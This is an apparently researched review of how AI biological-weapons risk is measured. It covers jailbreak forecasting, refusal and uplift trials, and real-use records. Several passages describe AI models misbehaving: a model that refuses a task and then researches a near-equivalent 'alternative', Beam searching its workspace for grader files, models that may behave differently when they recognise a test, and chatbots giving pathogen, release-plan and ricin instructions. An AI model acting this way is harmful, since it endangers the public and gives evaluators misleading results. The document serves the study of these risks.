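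Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, gives a reason to expect a straight line. It implies that −log *p* for the riskiest request shrinks by the same factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest request in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a dangerous answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. In base 10, −log *p* has fallen from 6 to 4, so it shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase.

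| Number of requests | Forecast for the riskiest one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 |

An ordinary test of the first 1,000 requests would almost certainly have come out clean.

Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, checked the method on requests about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. For each substance, they had a version of Claude trained only to be helpful write 100,000 requests. When they used 900 requests to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true probability 86 percent of the time. Across a wider range of sample sizes and models, 72 percent of forecasts were that close, but some misses were large enough to bring the average error to a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared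 with 72 percent for a simpler method. Low forecasts are more dangerous than high ones because they reassure the developer.

Many small probabilities can also add up. If each of 100,000 requests has a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer, an attacker who tries them all has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one, even though no single request works often enough to look like a jailbreak.

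Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific dangerous sentence, which takes little computation. In a smaller experiment, the team had Claude 3.5 Haiku generate 100 to 500 full answers to each request and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. In 75 percent of cases, their forecasts correctly predicted whether the riskiest request would work more than half the time. But a keyword is a crude sign of a useful answer, and these models are now old.

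The forecasts also require the sample to come from the same source as the later requests, so they don't cover an attacker who changes his requests in response to the model's answers. The experiments extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, but going from 1,000 test requests to a billion real ones requires a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues expect the line to hold that far, but they lacked the resources to check. The line is fitted to only ten points, so a slightly unusual sample could change the forecast considerably.

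Even so, this work weakens Amodei's third premise, that trying an input is the only way to discover that it works. Before anyone sends the next million requests, a developer can learn that at least one will probably succeed, though the method doesn't identify which one.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, investigated whether a model's internals could provide such warnings. They used three tiny models, with one, two and four layers, and estimated how often random inputs would make a particular token the model's top choice. They chose tokens for which this happens between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs, and found the true rates by running about four billion inputs. They then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to give a useful estimate.

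One approach searches for inputs that produce the token and corrects for their rarity. If the search makes an input 10,000 times more common than it would be by chance, each success with that input counts as one ten-thousandth. The other approach records the model's activations on ordinary inputs and estimates how often activations would vary enough to produce the token. Its best version splits each activation into two parts and combines parts from different inputs as if they varied independently, so 65,536 runs yield about four billion artificial ones.

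Both approaches did better than ordinary sampling, and searching for inputs did best. Searching is a form of red-teaming, so this mildly supports Amodei's premise. But Wu and Hilton point out that searching would be infeasible if a model computed a cryptographic hash, a function designed so that nobody can work backwards from an output to an input. Estimating the probability of a chosen output would still be easy. Their results concern single-token outputs from very small models, which are very different from several paragraphs of correct technical advice.

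### When a test misses what a model can do

These calculations depend on measuring the model properly. Under-elicitation means a test fails to draw out a model's full ability, and refusals are an obvious cause. SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 refused to answer more than 90 percent of the questions in a test on dangerous human pathogens, and GPT-5.4 refused 35 percent. Both scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the questions they answered.

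If a model refuses 90 percent of the questions and gets 70 percent of the rest right, its raw score is 7 percent. Experts' median score on this test is below 31 percent, so the model would look much weaker than an expert when it may be stronger. Leaving out the refusals can make the model look too strong, because the questions it answers may be easier. Developers can avoid both errors by giving testers a copy that does not refuse. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers such a "railfree" copy alongside the version OpenAI planned to launch.

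Trivial details can affect test results too. Reflection AI found that some models copied a dollar sign from the instructions into their answers, so the marking software treated correct answers as missing until the team fixed it. The number of attempts also affects the result. On a DNA design task with ten problems, Beam passed 82 percent of its completed attempts, but with three tries it solved every problem at least once, which is the result a persistent user gets.

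Refusal tests can also miss dangerous answers if they check only whether the model refused. SecureBio gave GPT-5.5 a set of tasks based on a dual-use protein design project. On one task, the model refused in every run, but in many runs it then researched an "alternative" that met many of the original task's criteria. A grader that checked only for a refusal would have counted those runs as safe.

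OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Update* reports that the company tests its models' ability at maximum reasoning effort to find an upper bound, but measures safety at the lowest setting because that is closest to how most people use them. Testing safety at the lowest setting is sensible for everyday harms but less reassuring for weapons, because the few dangerous users may well choose a higher setting, where the model might refuse more or less often.

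### When a model recognises a test

A test can also mislead if the model answers differently when the input looks like a test. The results then describe only how the model behaves when tested. Testing could therefore miss knowledge the model has, make its refusals look more reliable than they are, or both. In Betley's experiments, one fine-tuned model misbehaved mainly when a question had the same format as its training examples, which shows how narrow such effects can be.

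Reflection AI looked for signs of test recognition when it ran the DNA design task. Several models discussed how the software would probably grade their work. Two models, Beam and Inkling 1T, showed the strongest signs. Beam searched its workspace for file names that suggested graders, tests or expected answers. The searches found nothing useful and did not explain the scores. GLM-5.2 and Inkling 1T both got full marks, although GLM-5.2 barely discussed grading and Inkling 1T discussed it at length.

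On a web-browsing benchmark, Anthropic flagged 11 of Claude Opus 4.6's answers as unintended solutions. When it reran those questions with the leaked material blocked, eight answers were still correct, and the overall score fell only from 86.81 to 86.57 percent. But a developer with a clean refusal test most needs to know whether the model refuses dangerous requests more often when they look like a test, and this comparison doesn't measure that.

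Realistic questions, such as ones from past conversations, would give a model fewer clues that it is being tested. Wu and Hilton propose that, for the extreme case of a model that behaves well only in training, developers estimate the chance of catastrophic behaviour over a range of inputs wide enough to include anything the model might receive in use. Their current methods are nowhere near able to do this.

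### Decisions without proof

Developers have responded to this uncertainty partly by taking precautions without first showing that a model is dangerous. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards in its safety policy. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) covers ten kinds of biological evaluation, including knowledge questions, design tasks, red-teaming and uplift trials. After these evaluations, Anthropic could not rule out that the model gave the kind of help for which the policy requires ASL-3. Two months later, OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent its High rating in biology, also as a precaution. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was "treating" GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna as High.

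This approach requires the developer to show that a model is safe, which makes sense when the possible errors are so unequal. If the developer overestimates what the model can do, some biologists will get unnecessary refusals, but if it underestimates the model, people could die. However, no finite number of clean tests can bring the upper limit on the failure rate to zero, so the developer has to decide what failure rate it will accept before it can conclude that a model is safe enough.

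Companies also judge new models by comparing them with existing ones. *Section 2*, an online summary of the safety document for Claude Mythos Preview, explains that Anthropic's February 2026 policy puts less emphasis on deciding whether a model has crossed particular thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model does not go beyond the company's most capable one. That argument is reasonable if Anthropic judged the earlier model correctly, but any mistake in that judgment carries over to the new assessment.

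Reflection AI rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", although Beam came first among the 13 open-weight models on the test of dangerous human pathogens, with 61 percent. Under the company's policy, this rating means the model adds no material risk beyond comparable open-weight models. That may well be true, since the other leading models scored about 60 percent. But each new release changes the baseline, and a company cannot recall an open-weight model if it later changes its mind.

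Critics disagree about whether the tests overstate or understate the danger. Some think they overstate it. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* notes that OpenAI's o1 scored about 87 percent on WMDP, compared with 60 percent for experts, but that WMDP concentrates on theory. Even the VCT tests only advice, and the experts who helped make it had not found such advice essential. When SecureBio asked some of these experts whether they used language models in their work, all said no, though almost all thought a model as good as they were would speed up their research.

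Others think the tests understate the danger because the tests leave out the most hazardous material, give models few attempts and can become outdated as models improve. The newest automated test MCNAIR could find for Anthropic's CB-2 level was from May 2026, although Anthropic used its tests to assess Mythos 5.1 in September. All 13 models beat the expert reference on Reflection AI's pathogen test, so beating it no longer distinguishes a worrying model from the rest. SecureBio now runs a public dashboard partly to detect when this happens.

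Outsiders have trouble settling the argument because companies publish too little. Epoch AI argues that benchmarks are the only tests in use whose published results outsiders can interpret clearly, since they can usually see example questions. The public therefore has much stronger evidence about what models know than about what people could do with that knowledge.

Both criticisms may be right, because they apply to different tests. Knowledge benchmarks probably overstate what a beginner could do with a model, since someone experienced has already worked out what to ask. Refusal tests probably understate how often a determined person would get an answer, since that person can keep trying after the testers have to stop.

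## Trials with people: does the help work, and did experts foresee the results?

A model's score on a knowledge test can't show whether a beginner could use its advice, so researchers have run uplift trials. They give one group of people a language model and internet access, give another group only internet access, and set both groups the same task. If researchers assign people to the groups at random, a difference in results comes from either the model or luck, and they can use statistics to estimate how large a difference luck alone could produce.

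The first large trials, in 2024, asked people to write plans. For the research institute RAND's study *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest had experts, students and novices plan hypothetical attacks. The plans scored about the same with or without a model. Scores were slightly lower with one model than with the internet alone, and slightly higher with another. Participants used the public versions of the models, which often refused to help, so the results partly reflect those refusals.

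The same year, Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI avoided that problem in *Building an Early Warning System for LLM-aided Biological Threat Creation* by using a research version of GPT-4 with weaker guardrails. They tested 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. On a ten-point accuracy scale, biologists with the model scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students with the model scored 0.25 points higher. Neither gain was statistically significant, so chance could easily explain both. Both studies are now out of date because the models are so old, and a written plan was always weak evidence that its author could carry it out.

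### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. Active Site recruited 153 beginners around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 sessions of four hours each. Seventy-six had only the internet, while the other 77 also had the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. Everyone had four hours of training in how to use such models before learning which group they were in.

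The tasks stood in for reverse genetics, the process of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The three "core" tasks were keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus that can't copy itself unaided. The two supporting tasks were handling tiny volumes of liquid and measuring an amount of RNA. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory but no protocols, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. The scientists who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

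The team's preregistered main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with access to models did so, as did five of the 76 without access.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and models | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling liquids | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
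| Producing the virus | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

A ratio above 1 favours the models. Every interval in the table includes 1, so none of these differences is statistically significant.

### What nine completions can show

The result in the bottom row is too uncertain to show that models don't help. Its interval ranges from cutting a beginner's chance of finishing by three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. Active Site points out that with only nine completions in total, a couple of lucky or unlucky people could change the result.

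Suppose that models double a beginner's chance of finishing, from 4 percent to 8 percent. In about a quarter of such trials, four or fewer of the 77 people with models would still finish, and in about a fifth, five or more of the 76 people without models would finish. Both would happen together in about one trial in 20, which is bad luck, but researchers often see luck that bad.

The result is, however, strong evidence against a very large effect. Forecasters had expected 27 percent of the people with models to finish, or about 21 people. If that were the true rate, four or fewer would finish in less than one in a million trials.

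From pilot simulations, the team had assumed that 18.8 percent of people would finish without models and 40.4 percent with them, a gap wide enough to detect with about 75 people per group. Far fewer people finished than expected, and Hong and colleagues later calculated the trial's chance of detecting an effect at the lower completion rate. If models had doubled the odds of success, raising the completion rate from 6.6 to about 12 percent, the trial would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting it. If models had tripled the odds, the chance would have been 73 percent.

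The team also fitted a single statistical model to all five tasks, so that the estimate for each task draws on data from the others. The model allows for some participants being more skilled than others. For a typical task of this kind, access to language models multiplies a beginner's chance of success by an estimated 1.42, with a 95 percent range of 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches the one in the table by coincidence.) The estimated probability that language models help at all is 85.5 percent. For completing the three core tasks, the same analysis gives a ratio of 1.32, with a range of 0.69 to 2.35.

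The team devised this analysis after seeing the results. Researchers can usually find some method that makes disappointing data look better, so the figure of 1.42 deserves less trust than the planned comparison. But the later analysis uses far more of the data, and three other versions of it gave broadly similar pooled estimates. A modest benefit seems more likely than none, but the evidence for it is weak.

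### Getting further without finishing

Most participants failed partway through, and counting only completed tasks ignores how far they got, so Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into 22 steps. At 21 of those steps, a larger share of the people with models succeeded. The exception was the last step of assembling DNA. These results are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches the sixth step of a task has already passed the first five. An analysis that accounted for the order of the steps estimated an 81 to 96 percent probability, depending on the task, that models helped people get further.

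The clearest benefit was in growing cells. People with models succeeded about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts. Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 sessions, 80 percent of those with models succeeded, compared with 62.5 percent of those without. This difference is statistically significant on its own (*p* = 0.025), but the team tested several outcomes without correcting for the number of tests, which raises the odds that at least one result is significant by chance.

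Someone who gets further in eight weeks might finish in sixteen, but the trial can't show whether they would. Its conditions were harder than a real attempt in some ways and easier in others. Participants couldn't work outside sessions, study at home, email an expert or post a question on a forum, all of which a determined person would do. But the team gave them a working laboratory, the materials and a clear statement of each goal, simplified the DNA assembly, and didn't require them to join the tasks into one project.

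### A pilot at Los Alamos

Hong and colleagues note that other public hands-on laboratory studies have been much smaller or shorter than Active Site's trial. For *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues recruited ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no experience of laboratory biology. The task, which took about three days, was to put a gene into harmless bacteria and get them to make a protein. Five people had the internet and OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, and the other five had only the internet.

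On the first attempt, three of the five people with the model finished, compared with one of the five without it. If the model made no difference, a split at least this favourable to it would occur 26 percent of the time. After a second attempt, the model group had four successes. The paper reports three for the control group, but its counts of one on each attempt add up to two.

The staff also helped anyone who got stuck, which makes the completion rates hard to interpret. Romero-Severson and colleagues don't claim to have measured uplift, and they doubt that trials like this should aim for statistical significance, because people vary so much. They would rather observe closely where a model helps and where it fails. For example, in early runs with a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, the model kept telling people to press a red button that their machines didn't have. The o1 model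 didn't seem to have this problem, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down.

### Much larger gains on a computer

On written and computer-based tasks, models helped beginners far more. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 people at about the same time as the Active Site trial, with many of the same models. Ten had backgrounds such as English or philosophy and answered questions from six biology tests, switching between using models and using only the internet. The other 47 were programmers with technical backgrounds, and most did one long design or coding task under one of the two conditions. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

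Accuracy rose from about 5 percent without models to just over 17 percent with them, which is roughly three and a half times as high. The headline figure of "4.16 times more accurate" (95 percent interval, 2.63 to 6.87) is a ratio of odds, so most readers would take the difference to be slightly larger than it is. The effect is very large, and much larger than any in the Active Site trial.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1 percent with the internet and 27.7 percent with models, while expert virologists scored 22.2 percent. On a test about dangerous human pathogens, novices scored 10.4 percent with the internet and 41.3 percent with models, while experts scored 31.0 percent. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But this comparison favors the novices, because they had ample time and the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes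 per question.

The one task on which models gave no advantage was a long virology design problem. People with models scored 53.4 percent and people without them scored 58.2 percent, which is not a meaningful difference. Zhang and colleagues had given every participant the research paper that explained the key method. They suspect that models had less to add because participants could read about the method instead of searching for it. This explanation is only a guess, because an omission from the instructions and some refusals also affected the task. If it is right, much of the models' help on other tasks came from finding and explaining published science.

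### How hard was it to get answers?

According to the paper's summary, 89.6 percent of participants with models reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the safeguards. The main text makes the weaker claim that these participants gave no indication of difficulty. The team used language models to search participants' written comments for signs of trouble, but someone who met a refusal, reworded the question and moved on might never have mentioned it.

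Zhang and colleagues conclude that safeguards at the time hardly reduced dangerous use in realistic situations, which goes further than their evidence. The participants were answering test questions about biology, most of which a working scientist might ask, and safeguards are supposed to let many such questions through. The result does show that the safeguards of mid-2025 didn't hinder a beginner doing this kind of work. They might still have blocked someone with an openly harmful request.

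### Why the results diverge

The simplest explanation is that laboratory work requires more than correct answers. Someone who copies a correct answer from a model gets full credit on a written test, but in a laboratory they still have to understand the answer, find the materials and do everything by hand, often over several days. A test also gives credit for each question, while a laboratory procedure fails if any necessary step fails.

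In the Active Site trial, nobody could complete the core tasks without assembling the DNA, and only 16 percent of the people with models managed that. So even perfect help with the other two tasks could not have raised their completion rate above 16 percent.

Assembling DNA was also where the models gave the worst advice. The models had to analyse genetic sequences and recommend particular fragments and reagents, and Hong and colleagues found that they often got these wrong. People with models first requested materials sooner than people without them, but were no quicker to request the right ones. An experienced biologist might have noticed the mistakes, but a beginner has little to check an answer against, and a model's wrong answers read as fluently as its correct ones.

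The written trial had the same problem in a milder form. Most participants with models tried to verify what the models told them, yet when they said they were 100 percent confident, they were right only about 45 percent of the time. People without models were even more overconfident, and were right only about 35 percent of the time when they said the same. Misplaced confidence can waste a week of work in a laboratory, whereas on a test it loses one question.

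Users' skill in asking also matters. Leading models alone often beat the novices who were using them. On a test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49.2 percent alone, while novices with models scored 25.3 percent, even though they had access to better answers than the ones they submitted. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to do better. But on a test of very hard short-answer questions, novices with models scored 27.8 percent, while the best model alone scored 21.1 percent.

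Some of Zhang's participants had worked on testing language models, so they may have been better at questioning them than most people. In the Active Site trial, 40 percent of the people with models never uploaded a picture, though a photograph of struggling cells might have been the most useful thing to send. Use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens per person, and those who used the models more did no better at growing cells. This suggests that more use would not have been enough without better questions.

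The participants' opinions fit this account. Between weeks two and eight, people who could use models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people who couldn't became more convinced that a model would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

### Can practical skill be put into words?

These trials bear on an older dispute about tacit knowledge. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of weapons proliferation, argues that a lack of practical skill and good organisation has limited past weapons programmes more than a lack of information has. She studied state programmes, including the Soviet and American ones, and found that even teams with money and written protocols struggled to reproduce work done elsewhere without contact with people who had done it before. On this view, a chatbot supplies information, which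 was not the main thing these programmes lacked.

In *Contemporary AI Foundation Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey argue that safety assessments wrongly assume that building a biological weapon requires skills nobody can put into words. They point to people without formal training who succeeded at difficult technical work, including the Norwegian terrorist who made his own explosives in 2011. They also list "elements of success", the things a person must get right, and argue that a model can describe each in text. After questioning three models from 2024 about recovering a known virus from synthetic DNA, they judged the guidance accurate.

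Both cases have gaps. The Norwegian example concerns chemistry rather than biology, and nobody knows how many people tried something similar and failed. Brent and McKelvey judged the models' text themselves and did not have beginners follow it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's history predates language models and mostly concerns large, secret programmes to make weapons in quantity. Someone trying to make a small amount of a known pathogen would face fewer of those problems, but would also have far fewer colleagues to ask.

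Part of the disagreement comes from using "tacit knowledge" for two kinds of skill. Some knowledge is tacit only because nobody wrote it down, such as what to try first when a culture looks unhealthy. A model trained on thousands of papers and forum posts may well be able to state it. Other knowledge consists of physical skill and trained perception, which, like riding a bicycle, are hard to learn from a description. Brent and McKelvey are convincing about the first kind but much less so about the second.

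Neither position fully explains the Active Site results. Using only the internet, 55 percent of beginners managed to grow cells. This task was expected to depend most on tacit skill, because it takes sterile technique and an eye for healthy cells, which students normally learn from a mentor. The beginners' success counts against the strong version of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view, at least for this skill. But the popularity of YouTube suggests that people learned much of it by watching someone do it, and text alone might not have been enough.

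Models helped least with assembling DNA, which depends heavily on analysis that people can do at a computer. Part of the obstacle was that the models made mistakes, and newer models may make fewer. Reflection AI's Beam, for example, did well on a DNA design test, but that was a different task, so nobody can say how much such a model would have helped Active Site's participants. If bad sequence analysis held them back, though, a better model could remove that obstacle without teaching anybody a practical skill. The low success rate in producing the virus is harder to interpret, because participants could attempt it only after successfully growing cells.

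### Are beginners the right people to test?

Some biosecurity researchers think these trials study the wrong people. Experts know what to ask and can spot wrong answers, so they should benefit from better models well before beginners do. If so, trials with beginners give a late warning, because people with some training may have had useful help for years by the time untrained students can complete the whole workflow. Two past cases offer some support for this view. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with graduate degrees, and investigators attributed the 2001 letter attacks in the United States to a senior biodefence researcher.

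The usual reply is that untrained people far outnumber experts. The United States has roughly 300 million people without a doctorate in biology and perhaps 200,000 with one. If one person in a million in each group wanted to cause mass deaths, that would mean 300 untrained people and 0.2 experts. An expert would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed for the two groups to be equally dangerous. The ratio could be that high, because hardly any untrained person could succeed today, and an expert might also do more damage. But training doesn't guarantee success, since Aum's biological attacks failed even though it had trained members.

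People with some training but no experience of the particular task may matter most. They outnumber the specialists, can recognise many wrong answers, and often lack a specific piece of advice. No public laboratory trial appears to have tested either them or experts. Experts are harder to study than beginners because they differ so much from one another. For example, it would be unfair to compare someone who has just finished a biology PhD with a professor who has worked in virology for 20 years. One solution is to have each expert do two similar tasks in random order, one with a model and one without, and compare that person's two results.

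Written tests suggest that experts benefit. In OpenAI's 2024 study, experts gained more than students, though neither gain was statistically significant. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, Anthropic reported that biologists with PhDs scored 1.97 times as high on a written virus reconstruction task with the model as with the internet alone. These tests don't show how the same biologists would do in a laboratory.

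### Trials of newer models

Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial with models from 2026. The most recent comparable evidence comes from companies that test the models they sell by grading written plans, as OpenAI did in 2024. In its safety document for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic (2026) reported that experts who planned a catastrophic biological scenario with the help of models scored significantly higher than those with only the internet (0.64 compared with 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1). Even the best plans had flaws that kept the graders from calling them fully viable.

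An essay that one of the Active Site trial's authors wrote for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, explains why laboratory trials fall behind new models. Companies usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The Active Site trial took four people more than a year to prepare and run, and companies released four new leading models during its eight weeks of laboratory work. Participants could use GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 once these came out, but only in the last weeks.

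The trial cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million the essay gives for LAB-Bench, a widely used set of biology questions. The author thinks the main shortage is of people who can run such trials, and proposes running them about twice a year to check whether developers are still interpreting the quicker tests correctly. That would work for models that a company can restrict later if a trial has worrying results, but not for open-weight models.

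The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn many beginners into competent virologists in eight weeks, but much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026, which score higher on biology tests and can run design software themselves. Its most useful result now is that 6.6 percent of beginners could do this work with only the internet. Experts had disagreed widely about that figure before the trial, and it now provides a baseline for later results.

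### What experts predicted

Before the results came out, a group of experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) gave a median prediction that 12 percent of people would complete the core tasks with the internet alone and 27 percent with models. The actual figures were 6.6 percent with the internet alone and 5.2 percent with models. The forecasters overestimated how well beginners would do in both groups, and they expected models to more than double the completion rate. Hong and colleagues note that forecasters also tend to overestimate the effects of treatments in social science experiments, so this error may be only partly about AI.

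The result surprised most of the experts and superforecasters, according to the essay for METR, and several lowered their estimates of the current risk somewhat. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that participants' estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they learned the results. They had also seen one another's forecasts by then, so some of that agreement may come from people following the group. The participants thought that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the risk of an outbreak would be about twice as high. Presumably they expect other obstacles, such as difficulty getting materials or lack of motive, to stop most people who gain the skill.

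In the same institute's broader study from a year earlier, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled forecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. For 2028, the year given in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the risk at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if language models reached several hypothetical abilities. If the yearly risk stayed the same for ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 3 percent at the lower rate and 14 percent at the higher one.

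One of those abilities was matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most participants did not expect a model to do this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 already did when SecureBio ran the test on it in the spring of 2025.

So experts underestimated how soon models would pass the test and then overestimated how much models would help people in a laboratory. A model passing the test therefore doesn't establish that the current risk is 1.5 percent. The experts gave that figure for a set of abilities, and they probably assumed that a model with those abilities would greatly help its users. The Active Site trial is the best evidence on that assumption, and it found that the assumption mostly failed for beginners in mid-2025. Experts have so far only been able to guess whether it would also fail for a trained biologist using a model from this year, and their record on such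 guesses is poor.

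## Records of real use: transcripts, company reports and criminal cases

Participants in uplift trials work on harmless tasks that researchers have chosen, but records of real use include conversations in which people asked about actual weapons, and a few of those people may have meant to use one. The records come from experts who saved transcripts while probing chatbots, companies that monitor their users, and police investigations.

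### What experts got chatbots to write

The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* reprints a New York Times report from April 2026, for which scientists shared more than a dozen chatbot conversations. In the summer of 2025, an AI company hired David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, to test a chatbot before its release, and it answered questions he had not thought to ask. Relman recalls that it explained how to make a well-known pathogen resistant to treatment, then described a plan for releasing the pathogen that included a security weakness in a large public transport system and ways to avoid capture. The company added some safeguards afterwards, but Relman thought they were not enough.

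Relman asked the newspaper not to name the pathogen, and a confidentiality agreement prevents him from naming the company. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the plan would have worked, or whether the publicly released version would have given the same answer.

Other transcripts came from products that anyone could use. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT, got Google's Gemini to rank livestock diseases by the economic damage they could do. Claude gave him a recipe for a new toxin to sterilise rodents, which he thinks a biologist could easily adapt to people. An anonymous scientist asked Google's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, for a protocol to make a virus that once caused a pandemic. The 8,000-word answer contained errors, but he thought it could still have helped someone significantly.

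In one of Esvelt's conversations, ChatGPT declined to model how biological material, including pollen, spreads through the air, because the information would be too easy to misuse. It then modelled the spread of pollen over a large city. Uppaal and colleagues would call this poor execution, since the model had already identified the risk.

All three companies replied that the conversations did not contain enough detail for someone to cause harm. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, said there was an enormous difference between "plausible-sounding text" and what a person would need to act. OpenAI said the airborne example did not "meaningfully increase someone's ability to cause real-world harm". Google's biologists judged that the Gemini conversations, which came from an older model, contained only harmless public information. Google added that its newest models no longer answer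 the more serious questions, including the request for the virus protocol.

Sanderford's distinction fits the Active Site trial, in which few of the beginners with models finished the work, but it is less reassuring about people with training. The Times showed the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. Jens Kuhn said the logistical details could help skilled biologists refine a plan, because experienced people have less trouble making a virus than turning it into a weapon. Gustavo Palacios doubted that an amateur could build a virus, comparing the task to taking apart a Swiss watch and putting it back together, but he too was concerned about experienced users. Moritz Hanke found some of the strategies for spreading infection "remarkably creative and realistic".

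The companies and the critics also disagree about facts that the public can't examine. The Times and its sources rightly withheld the most dangerous passages, but those passages would settle whether an answer was good enough to act on. Readers have to rely on the judgement of either the companies that sell the models or the scientists who have warned about them for years. The Times is also suing OpenAI over copyright.

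Esvelt also chose which conversations to share, and the report doesn't give the total number he tried. A dozen alarming answers in 50 conversations would suggest a much higher rate than a dozen in 5,000. The transcripts are good evidence that leading chatbots have produced such text, but they don't reliably indicate how often.

### What ordinary users asked

In July 2026, the Wall Street Journal published an investigation into people who used ChatGPT for their own purposes. A Romanian summary by Antena 3, *WSJ*, reports that hundreds of users around the world asked how to make and use poisons and biological weapons after OpenAI improved the model in the summer of 2025. In several cases, the chatbot gave step-by-step instructions. Some users asked how to spread pathogens through the air, and one wanted to make a common virus resistant to its vaccine. Users also asked Claude, Gemini and xAI's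 Grok similar questions.

Pearl (2026), in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, notes that the Journal doesn't fully explain how anyone detected these conversations, though it strongly implies that they were real use and not tests. The claims in the investigation also differ in where they come from:

| Claim | Source |
|---|---|
| Most of the requests concerned poisons | OpenAI's own figures |
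| A high-school student with an interest in biology could follow some of the answers | Unnamed OpenAI employees |
| Experts in biology and terrorism reviewed the conversations and judged some answers "deadly accurate" | Unnamed people familiar with the matter |
| One user got detailed instructions for making ricin, a lethal toxin, and said he meant to kill his parents | Unnamed people familiar with the matter |
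| It is unclear whether users wanted weapons or were testing the chatbots' limits | Unnamed people familiar with the conversations |
| OpenAI can detect and disrupt attempts to get harmful biological information | An OpenAI spokeswoman |

The claim about accuracy matters most but has the weakest support, because it comes from unnamed people describing what other unnamed people concluded. It may well be true, since OpenAI employees would have had access to the conversations and reviewers with relevant training could recognise a correct answer. But "some" could mean three conversations or a hundred, and an accurate answer about a common poison is much less alarming than one about a pathogen.

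Digi.no's *KI-chatboter blir lurt til å gi oppskrifter på biologiske våpen* (2026) reports that the chatbot in the ricin case provided the instructions before the user mentioned his parents. A safeguard that looked for a stated intention to harm would have found it only after he had the answer. It could still have prompted a call to the police, but the Journal reports that OpenAI suspended the accounts without telling the authorities. OpenAI says it notifies them when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk to others. No US federal law requires it to, but a bill that Republican congressman Nathaniel Moran introduced in May would make companies report evidence of dangerous threats.

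A single answer is also a small part of what an attacker would need. NTI's *Risky Business* describes OpenAI's finding that someone would probably have to question a model repeatedly for weeks or months to develop a biological weapon. OpenAI finds this somewhat reassuring because a long project gives it more chances to notice. Those extra chances depend on the user staying with one company and one account.

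### The reported change to GPT-5's rating

According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, the Journal also reported that OpenAI internally flagged GPT-5 as high-risk in the summer of 2025 because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards. OpenAI lowered the rating that autumn, even though employees had kept finding problematic answers after the release. Executives reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often, because that could block health researchers.

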